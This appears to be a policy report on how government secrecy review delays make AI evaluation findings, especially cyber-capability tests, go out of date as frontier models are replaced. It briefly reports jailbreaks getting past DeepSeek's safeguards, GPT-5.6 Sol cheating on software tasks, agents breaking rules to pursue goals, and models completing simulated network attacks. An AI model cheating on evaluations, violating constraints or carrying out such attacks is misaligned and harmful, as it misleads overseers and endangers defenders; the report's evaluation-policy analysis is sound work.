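Reviewers have reason to be slow, because approving a draft that contains a secret is a mistake others can trace to them, while taking an extra month usually means only a missed target. Just Security notes that agencies routinely miss their deadlines because they face no consequences for it. The Pentagon told GAO that it was not "at liberty to streamline" its reviews because protecting national security information was of paramount importance.

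The 2024 rules may have made reviewers more cautious. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have promised not to punish authors over information that their own reviewers approved. The promise is fair to authors, but it leaves the reviewer as the obvious person to blame.

Officials can also delay a review deliberately. In Bolton's case, the career reviewer concluded that the book no longer contained classified information, but White House officials told her not to issue a final decision. A political appointee with no experience of this kind of review then conducted another one, apparently to delay a book that criticised the president. Officials may be able to stop an embarrassing article without finding a secret in it, by reviewing it until people lose interest.

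Closer scrutiny has had mixed results in speeding up the Pentagon's work with GAO. When GAO measured how promptly the Pentagon held opening meetings for audits, the share held late fell from 29% to 11% over four periods. But the Pentagon's reviews of draft reports got slower despite two years of similar attention. A manager can get a meeting held on time by scheduling it, but a review may depend on an expert in another agency who has more urgent work.

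### Clearances and secure rooms

An agency that hires more reviewers has to wait for each one to get a security clearance, which for some AI findings would have to be at the Top Secret level. A 2004 law requires agencies, as far as is practical, to decide at least 90% of applications within an average of 60 days. In 2024 the Pentagon agency that carries out most background investigations reported that Top Secret cases took roughly eight months on average.

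Even the official averages may be too low. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, summarised a GAO audit of figures that seven agencies submitted for one quarter of 2024. The audit found errors in 86% of the timeliness statistics, and nearly a third of those differed from GAO's recalculation by at least 20%. Several agencies had left out slow cases they should have counted.

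Reviewers of the most sensitive intelligence also have to work in specially protected rooms. If an agency runs out of this space, it must build or convert more and wait for security officials to approve it, which can easily take months. An AI specialist hired in January might still lack a clearance, or a desk in a protected room, by summer.

When a finding must be reviewed within a month, the agency has to rely on people who already have both a security clearance and the relevant technical expertise. AI evaluation is a small field, so some of the best-qualified reviewers are probably the testers themselves, and reviewing a colleague's draft takes them away from testing the next model.

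## How quickly frontier models replace one another

Reviewers can take a month or more over a draft, and in that time the developer may release a better model than the one the draft describes. Between August 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released eight flagship models, typically ten or eleven weeks apart, while Google released fewer.

### Counting the releases

A flagship is the most capable general-purpose model that a developer offers to the public. Point releases such as GPT-5.1 count if they became the flagship. Google's public previews also count because anyone could use them, but Claude Mythos Preview doesn't because Anthropic gave it to only a few organisations. Cheaper versions and models built for one purpose, such as coding, don't count either. Names don't reliably identify flagships. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, but by late September "Sol"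 meant a cheaper model ranked below GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the dates come from the developers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records when each model reached the company's API, the interface for programmers, and Google keeps similar release notes. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company might retire each current model, which is a year after its release. The date for OpenAI's newest flagship comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

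| Release date | Developer | Model | Days since the developer's previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Jun 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | – |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | – |
| 13 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 98 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 154 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 28 |
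| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 84 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| 24 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 50 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 |
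| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 236 |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |

The release intervals in the last column have these medians:

| Developer | Number of intervals | Median days | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 70 | 12 | 111 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 75 | 28 | 98 |
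| Google | 3 | 154 | 93 | 236 |
| All three | 17 | 75 | 12 | 236 |

A few of these dates are debatable. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations first and reached most customers over the following days. The US government also delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol and interrupted access to Fable 5.

Anthropic's median hardly changes if restricted models are treated differently. Counting Mythos Preview but not the weaker Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that followed it would make the median 71 days. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model from September 2025 that beat Opus 4.1 on many tests, would lower it to about 63 days.

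Google's median is much less reliable, because it rests on three intervals. Counting from March 2025, when the public could first use early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, would raise it to 236 days. The gap in 2026 is long partly because Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). During that gap, Google released four models in its cheaper Flash line, from 3.5 to 3.8, and described the first as its most intelligent model for sustained work on coding and similar tasks. If those four counted as flagships, Google's median would fall to 63 days.

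### What a new version number means

Counting only whole-number versions misses most of the changes in frontier models, because version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. That count gives about one change a year. OpenAI took 392 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and Google took 329 days to get from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon.

GPT-6 brought only modest gains on some tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI's score rose from 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% with GPT-6 Astra (InfoQ, 2026). The change was more serious in cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its own "critical" level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step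 human guidance.

A point release can matter mainly because it is cheaper. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the saving carries over to hacking, an attacker on a fixed budget could make about three times as many attempts.

One of the largest jumps came in the shortest interval in the table, 12 days. The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance projects AI models complete to a professional standard. Fable 5 completed 16.1%, about double the score of Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. Anthropic had made at least some of that progress earlier. Fable 5 belongs to a more powerful class of model, which a few organisations had been using since early April, as *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* recounts.

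### Measuring the pace of improvement

Scores on a single test are hard to compare over time, partly because models eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, describes the index as calibrated on about 165 models, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scores 149.9. The index measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ widely in hacking ability.

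METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task AI can handle. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a "time horizon" of four hours can complete about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, though it may finish them much faster. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After revising its tests in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

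AISI applied the same idea to hacking in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, estimating that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, measured how quickly AI agents improve at a task with practice and found that this speed was doubling every three months in newer agents.

A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. Over a typical release interval of 75 days, that is growth of about 24% if the doubling time is eight months and about 50% if it is four. The next flagship should therefore usually handle noticeably longer tasks than the one it replaces, but a single replacement rarely makes the old results worthless.

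These estimates are rough. The METR and AISI figures predate Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, and the pace may have quickened since. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in eight months, but it started at 2.5%, and growth from such a low base can look dramatic. Cheating is a newer problem, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, which makes Sol's successes harder to interpret.

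### Changes of leader

The median gap between flagship releases across the three developers was 17 days. Not every new flagship became the strongest model. Opus 4.5, for example, scored almost exactly the same on the ECI as GPT-5, which was already more than three months old. The overall leader must therefore change less often than every 17 days. How often it changes depends on the test, because one company may lead at coding while another leads at biology.

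An official who wants to know the worst that a member of the public could do with AI needs an assessment of the most capable public model. If Anthropic releases a model that is better at cyber attacks than OpenAI's current flagship, a report on that flagship no longer describes the worst case, even though OpenAI hasn't changed anything.

### When old models disappear

Models usually stay in service long after a better one arrives. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it, and plans to retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027, after about 14 months. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after release, and will have released at least seven later flagships by then. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and OpenAI normally gives six months' notice for generally available models.

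Consumer apps replace models faster, so a model can disappear from the app most people use while businesses keep running it for another year. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after its release. GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, after four months, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

Developers can withdraw preview models with little warning. On 26 February 2026 Google announced that it would shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 9 March, 111 days after its release. It then redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, it also began sending requests for that model to 3.8 Flash. A tester who reran an old script to check her results might not realise that she was testing a different model.

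### Why release dates understate the pace

Developers have their models for some time before the public does. AISI published an account of its Mythos tests 57 days before the release of Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, so that model also existed well before its release date. Developers rarely say when they finished training a model, so the usual head start is hard to estimate, but their staff and chosen partners often use a stronger model than the latest one in the table.

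Some customers also get the same model with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5 is identical to Fable 5 except for Fable's limits on what users can do. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google offers approved users a version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive security work. The public release date is a poor guide to when these users got access.

Models also keep changing under the same name, as GPT-4o did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had weakened their understanding of images. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. Between May and October it released five versions under the name chat-latest. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI thought some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 had missed last-minute improvements.

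Settings also affect how well a model performs in tests. GPT-5 reasoned at a medium level by default, whereas GPT-5.1 does no extended reasoning unless the user asks for it, so a tester who left both on their defaults would be comparing different amounts of reasoning. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a METR finding that, on some tasks, the way testers set a model up made much more difference than a new version did. They also calculate that if a poor choice on each of nine aspects of the set-up preserved 90% of performance, the model would show only 39% of what it could do (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). They acknowledge that the nine wouldn't be independent in practice, but a developer could still make an old model much more capable by improving its tools.

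Stricter safeguards may make the public version of a stronger model less useful to an attacker than its predecessor, at least until somebody finds a way around them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with stricter cyber safeguards, which the company said might hinder some legitimate security research.

### Chinese open-weight models

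The table leaves out Chinese models with published weights, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These models are the main alternative for anyone who wants a capable AI system without an American developer's restrictions, and no American review delays their release.

Chinese models are still some months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged about seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The average may have changed since then, and the gap could be smaller in a particular skill such as hacking. By early July, about three months after Mythos Preview appeared, the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool that it said matched Mythos in cyber capability. That is the company's own claim about a product, and it doesn't show that anyone could download an equally capable model.

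Chinese developers may also catch up faster by training on American models' answers. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If the seven-month average still holds, anyone can download a model comparable to an American flagship after nearly three typical release intervals. By then, the American developer has probably replaced the original at least twice.

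## Which evaluation findings go out of date, and how fast

Some findings about a model become useless when the developer replaces it, while others still hold. The water-plant tester's report might include the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, an attack it failed to complete, a weakness in its safeguards, the design of the test, and a general account of how an attacker could use AI against a water system. If review takes two months, some of this may be out of date by the time the report is published.

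### Capability scores

A score describes one version of one model, so it can mislead as soon as a better version appears. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* named V3.1 as the best of the three, but DeepSeek had released a successor the day before, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*.

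CAISI's broader finding that the best American models outperform DeepSeek's still holds for the new DeepSeek model. In CAISI's evaluation, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1 did. The new model scores 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six points below GPT-5, one of the American models in the comparison. When the margin is wide, a ranking can stay correct after the scores behind it go out of date.

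CAISI dated a later verdict more carefully. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model the most capable from a Chinese developer "at the time of its release" in November 2025. Later releases can't make that statement false, but readers can't learn from it which Chinese model is the most capable now.

### Findings that a model can't do something

AISI tests whether models can carry out complete attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on an industrial control system, so it is probably the AISI test closest to the water-plant example. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

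That result was out of date after 30 days. On 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026) noted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the update came a month after the model's launch.

AISI had warned that the model's failure in April didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the parts of the range that imitate ordinary office computers.

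A failure can also turn into a success without any change to the model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on AISI's ranges and found that they got further when they used more computing, with no sign of levelling off. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt, and expected that a larger allowance would have helped. An attacker with more money, or better prompts and tools, might therefore have succeeded on the same day that the official testers recorded a failure.

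The newest example comes from a much harder range called Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 56 days after Sol. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the public might not be able to get the same results. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

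### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, a finding like this may apply only until the developer fixes the weakness. The developer therefore needs to know quickly, and a short delay before telling the public may even be useful. But R1-0528 has published weights, so the finding will always apply to the copies people have already downloaded.

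A successor model may have the same weakness or a different one. AISI tested DeepSeek's later V4-Pro model on hacking tasks in 2026 and easily got past the few refusals it met. The test differed from CAISI's, but the result suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards were still weak.

Results are less predictable for misconduct by the models themselves. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios to see how often they broke rules in pursuit of a goal. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, with the largest increases in xAI's Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9). The older results would therefore have overstated misconduct in some of the new models and understated it in others.

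### Methods of testing

A test stops distinguishing between strong models once they all pass it. Experts spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and models solved it at the first attempt (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). The fastest run cost about $50. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

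By May, AISI could no longer use its collection of shorter hacking tasks to find the longest task Mythos Preview could complete. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time, even though AISI had capped its tokens to make the test harder.

Estimates of the pace of progress also go out of date. AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks dates from November 2025. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI published that figure in May, by which time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. So for about three months AISI had evidence that its public estimate was too slow, and the new estimate was probably also too slow when it was published.

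*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a general problem in which benchmarks degrade faster than researchers can replace them. Models reach the top score, test questions leak into their training data, and developers optimise for the test. Keeping the questions private, as CAISI did with some benchmarks in its DeepSeek evaluation, can help with leaks and may keep a test useful for longer. But it doesn't stop models from becoming good enough to answer the questions.

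An old test can still measure weaker models. In April, Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. In July, AISI was still using the simulation to measure how far models with published weights lagged behind the frontier.

### General accounts of how AI could assist an attack

The most general findings may last longest. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and no later model has made that advice obsolete.

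AISI also expected other models to gain the same ability, and within a month it reported that GPT-5.5 had solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. They treated this as a reason for calm. The similar results may show that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but they also mean a second company had a model with similar abilities.

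This kind of account would go out of date if most organisations fixed the weaknesses it describes. A slow review barely affects its accuracy, but defenders lose time they could have spent preparing.

### Why old reassurances are more dangerous

AISI's April report found that the model it tested could attack weakly defended networks. AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the test networks had no active defenders. By December, GPT-6 Astra had broken into a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The finding about weakly defended networks was still true, but the uncertainty about well-defended ones had become much less reassuring.

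A tester needs only one example to show that an available model can do something dangerous, and that finding stays true for as long as people can use that model or an equally capable one. Showing that no available model can do it would require testing them all, and a single new release could make that finding false. New flagship models usually improve on their predecessors, and the old models often stay in service, so the list of things that AI can do mostly gets longer.

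A reassuring result also depends on how hard the testers tried. If a model completes a task, the testers know it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or they may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

An alarming finding can even become more relevant with age. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. When AISI first tested Opus 4.5, Anthropic could restrict who used it. By June, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability and remove its safeguards.

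Alarming findings sometimes go out of date. A developer may fix a safeguard or withdraw a model, or the makers of vulnerable software may patch it. A finding may also have overstated the danger from the start, for example because nobody was defending the test network.

A false alarm might lead a water company to disconnect equipment it needs, or a developer to postpone a useful model. But a programmer who repairs the pump software still removes a real flaw, even if the current model refuses to exploit it. An operator who relies on an old reassurance may leave the flaw in place and have no reason to check again.

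Some developers already treat reassuring results as temporary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to set "alert thresholds" below the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, to warn the company if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. The plan includes a "safety buffer" to allow for progress between tests but doesn't specify its size, which is one reason the reviewers gave the company only 10% for evaluation frequency.

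Official review could make the public record too reassuring. A reviewer looking for secrets has reason to hold back a report that a model can shut down a water plant. A report that the model failed gives an attacker much less help, so the reviewer may approve it sooner. If that happens often, the first findings to be published will tend to be reports of failure, which go out of date soonest.

### How old academic findings are when they appear

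Academic research shows roughly how old AI findings can be even without secrecy review. In auditing or drug regulation, evidence may stay valid for years, but *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) warns that evidence about AI may become obsolete in months or weeks. Three studies from 2026 measure how far published research lags behind current models.

#### Frontier Lag

*Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, screened 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of these papers, the audit could compare the best model each paper tested with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year.

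The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if researchers ran the tests on the day of publication, because better models would have been available by then, and 3.83 points if they ran them a year before publication.

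Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was only 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but these papers may not be typical. Medical papers were much more likely than coding papers to give a date, and researchers who report dates may take more care to test recent models. There is strong evidence that papers lag behind the frontier, but much weaker evidence of how far.

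Readers may not notice the gap, because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular models tested. If researchers find that an old model can't diagnose a disease and write that "AI" can't, their conclusion may become false even though their measurement of that model remains correct.

Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative verdicts had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no clear link. Academic scepticism about AI therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from tests of weaker models. The check doesn't show whether the negative verdicts went out of date sooner after publication, which is what matters when comparing reassuring findings with alarming ones.

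#### The medical study

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from a medical database. For the 5,775 that named a model with a known release date, they measured the lag between the release of the newest model in the study and the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

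The lag varied by study design. The differences in the table are relative to other studies that collected original data, and are adjusted for publication date.

| Study design | Age of newest model relative to comparison group | Studies naming a discontinued model family |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 4.62 quarters older | 62.1% |
| Review | 3.51 quarters older | 64.8% |
| Observational study | No clear difference | – |
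| Comparative evaluation | 1.12 quarters newer | 24.9% |
| Preprint | 1.13 quarters newer | 15.6% |

Doctors generally trust randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, more than other study designs, but in this field they were among the slowest to cover new models. Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, were much more current.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to which models researchers chose to study. Among model families that developers were still updating, randomised trials were hardly further behind than other studies. If Bin Tareaf and colleagues are right, trials could become much more current without being run any faster.

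However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. Only 22 randomised trials fell into the group with current model families. The method also treated each study as if it had used the latest release in its model family, so a slow trial that used an early GPT-4 could look more current than it was. And a trial might start with a current model but finish after the developer had stopped updating it. The method would count this as a choice of an old model, even though the cause was the length of the trial.

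#### The Half-Lives audit

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 papers and reports published in the year to 17 July 2026. The newest model in each had a median age of 281 days at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. One journal published an article three days after accepting it, but the article's newest model was already about 287 days old.

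In 35 of the 40 cases, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the models. Only three papers clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the papers by hand to cover a wide variety of subjects and coded them alone, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is across the field.

The more useful part of the audit may be its distinction between a model's age and a claim's currency, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after the technology has changed. Iacono proposes judging each claim separately:

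| Type of claim | How quickly it ages | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do, or how it ranks | Quickly, after a major successor or a change in the test set-up | Date the claim, identify the exact model, list later releases and retest some cases if the conclusion might change |
| How a product behaves, such as what it refuses | Quickly, when the product or its rules change | Record the full set-up and say which changes would require another look |
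| The kinds of mistakes a model makes | Variable, since a pattern may persist when scores improve | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slowly | Check whether the effect depends on the model's abilities |

Under this scheme, a researcher would choose a small set of cases in advance, perhaps the hardest or the most important for safety, and run them on each successor model instead of repeating every test. She would publish the new results beside the original ones. Nobody has yet tested whether such a small set reliably predicts what a full repeat would find.

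Iacono puts claims that AI can do something in the same category as claims that it can't. For security findings, it would be better to separate them. If the water-plant tester has shown that a model can complete the attack, a quick check on the successor would be useful, but the check is much more important if she has reported that the model can't, because a new release could make her report dangerously wrong.

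### What these studies cannot show

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a result isn't wrong just because it came from an older model. None of the three studies repeated the original experiments on newer models, so they don't show how many conclusions would have changed. Even successive models from one company improve unevenly. Iacono cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.6 scored 5.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 on one test and 15.1 points higher on another.

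The studies don't measure delays from classification either. Academics may test an old model because it is cheap, they started with it, or they can't get access to a better one. Government testers sometimes have a model before the public does. AISI published its first Mythos results six days after Anthropic announced the model, so official findings can be much more current than those in a typical journal article.

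The academic figures are a better baseline for the former tester who wants to publish an article of her own, because the review would add to the usual delay. A 30-day review would add about 8% to the median lag of the journal articles in Iacono's audit and more than 50% to that of the preprints.

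## What a review delay costs: a worked comparison

What a review costs depends on how much useful time the finding has left when the review begins. For a result that goes out of date when a successor appears, a simple formula gives the share of the model's time as its developer's newest that remains on the day the finding comes out:

*s* = 1 − (*E* + *R* − *A*)/*L*

*E* is the testing time, *R* is the review time, *A* is the number of days the testers had the model before its release, and *L* is the release interval. The finding is published *E* + *R* − *A* days after the model's release. If this number is negative, the finding comes out before the model does, and *s* counts as 1. If it is greater than *L*, the successor comes out before the finding, and *s* counts as 0.

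### Working through the formula

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer replaces its flagship model after 90 days and that testing takes 21 days. The Pentagon's security reviews averaged 74 days in GAO's final audit, though that average covers only six drafts. If testers get the model on its release day and the review takes 74 days, the finding comes out five days after the successor. If they get the model 30 days before release and the review takes just as long, the finding comes out with about 28% of the model's time as the flagship remaining. With no early access but a review that meets the Pentagon's 30-day deadline, about 43% remains.

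Real flagships have had less time than that, with a median interval of 75 days across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table compares the two intervals and adds a 54-day review, the average length of sensitivity reviews in the same audit.

| Review time (days) | Early access (days) | Days from release to publication | Share left if *L* = 90 | Share left if *L* = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0 | 95 | 0% | 0% |
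| 74 | 30 | 65 | 28% | 13% |
| 54 | 0 | 75 | 17% | 0% |
| 54 | 30 | 45 | 50% | 40% |
| 30 | 0 | 51 | 43% | 32% |
| 30 | 30 | 21 | 77% | 72% |

Each extra day of early access makes up for one day of review. An agency without early access would have to finish its review in about 16 days to publish with half of a 75-day interval left. With 30 days of early access, it would have about 46 days. DIA allows three weeks to review even a short article, which would be too long for an agency that starts on release day.

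The 17 measured intervals vary widely around the median. Without early access, a finding that spent 74 days in review would have come out before the successor model in only four of them. A 30-day review would have raised that to 13. Keeping the 74-day review but giving testers the model 30 days early would have raised it to 12.

Three weeks may be too short for the testing itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because of faults in its systems or the tasks. People then check whether the model cheated.

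METR also warns of a possible "significant gap" between starting a measurement and publishing it. Its update log gives an idea of how long that gap is. METR added six of the seven flagships that the three companies released between November 2025 and early March 2026 to its page. It did so 15 to 77 days after their release, with a median of about 46 days, and no government secrecy review was involved. Adding a 30-day review would have used up the whole of a typical release interval. An official tester might do better by putting the most dangerous models first, since METR says it has limited capacity and doesn't try to cover everything.

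### Growth during the review

AI models also keep improving while a draft waits. If the length of the tasks that the best models can handle doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*) during a review of *R* days. For *R* = 74 and *D* = 120, that factor is about 1.5. Suppose the water-plant tester writes that the best model succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that take an expert four hours. By the time her reviewers approve the draft, the best model can probably succeed at half of the six-hour tasks.

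AISI's most recent published doubling time for hacking is 4.7 months, or about 143 days, which gives a factor of 1.43. Leaving out any single model moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the factor to between 1.40 and 1.51. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which gives 1.49. AISI's older estimate of eight months gives only 1.23, so anyone still relying on it would have thought a slow review much less harmful.

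The true factor may be higher, since later models beat even the 4.7-month trend, but it is becoming hard to say by how much. The longest task in AISI's hacking collection would take an expert 12 hours, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warned in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Human benchmarks for the long tasks are weak too, because when METR enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

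The growth factor depends only on the doubling time, which seems more reliable than the task lengths themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in a 4.2-month doubling time would put the growth factor for a 74-day review between about 1.44 and 1.56. The analysis couldn't rule out bias from METR giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

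A factor of 1.5 doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for current flagships, which are well past 30 minutes.

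A stronger objection is that tests exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam reconstructed the benchmark lengths from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Hacking may also be closer to a benchmark than most office work is, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has succeeded. Even so, 1.5 is only a rough guide to how much more damage real attackers can do after 74 days.

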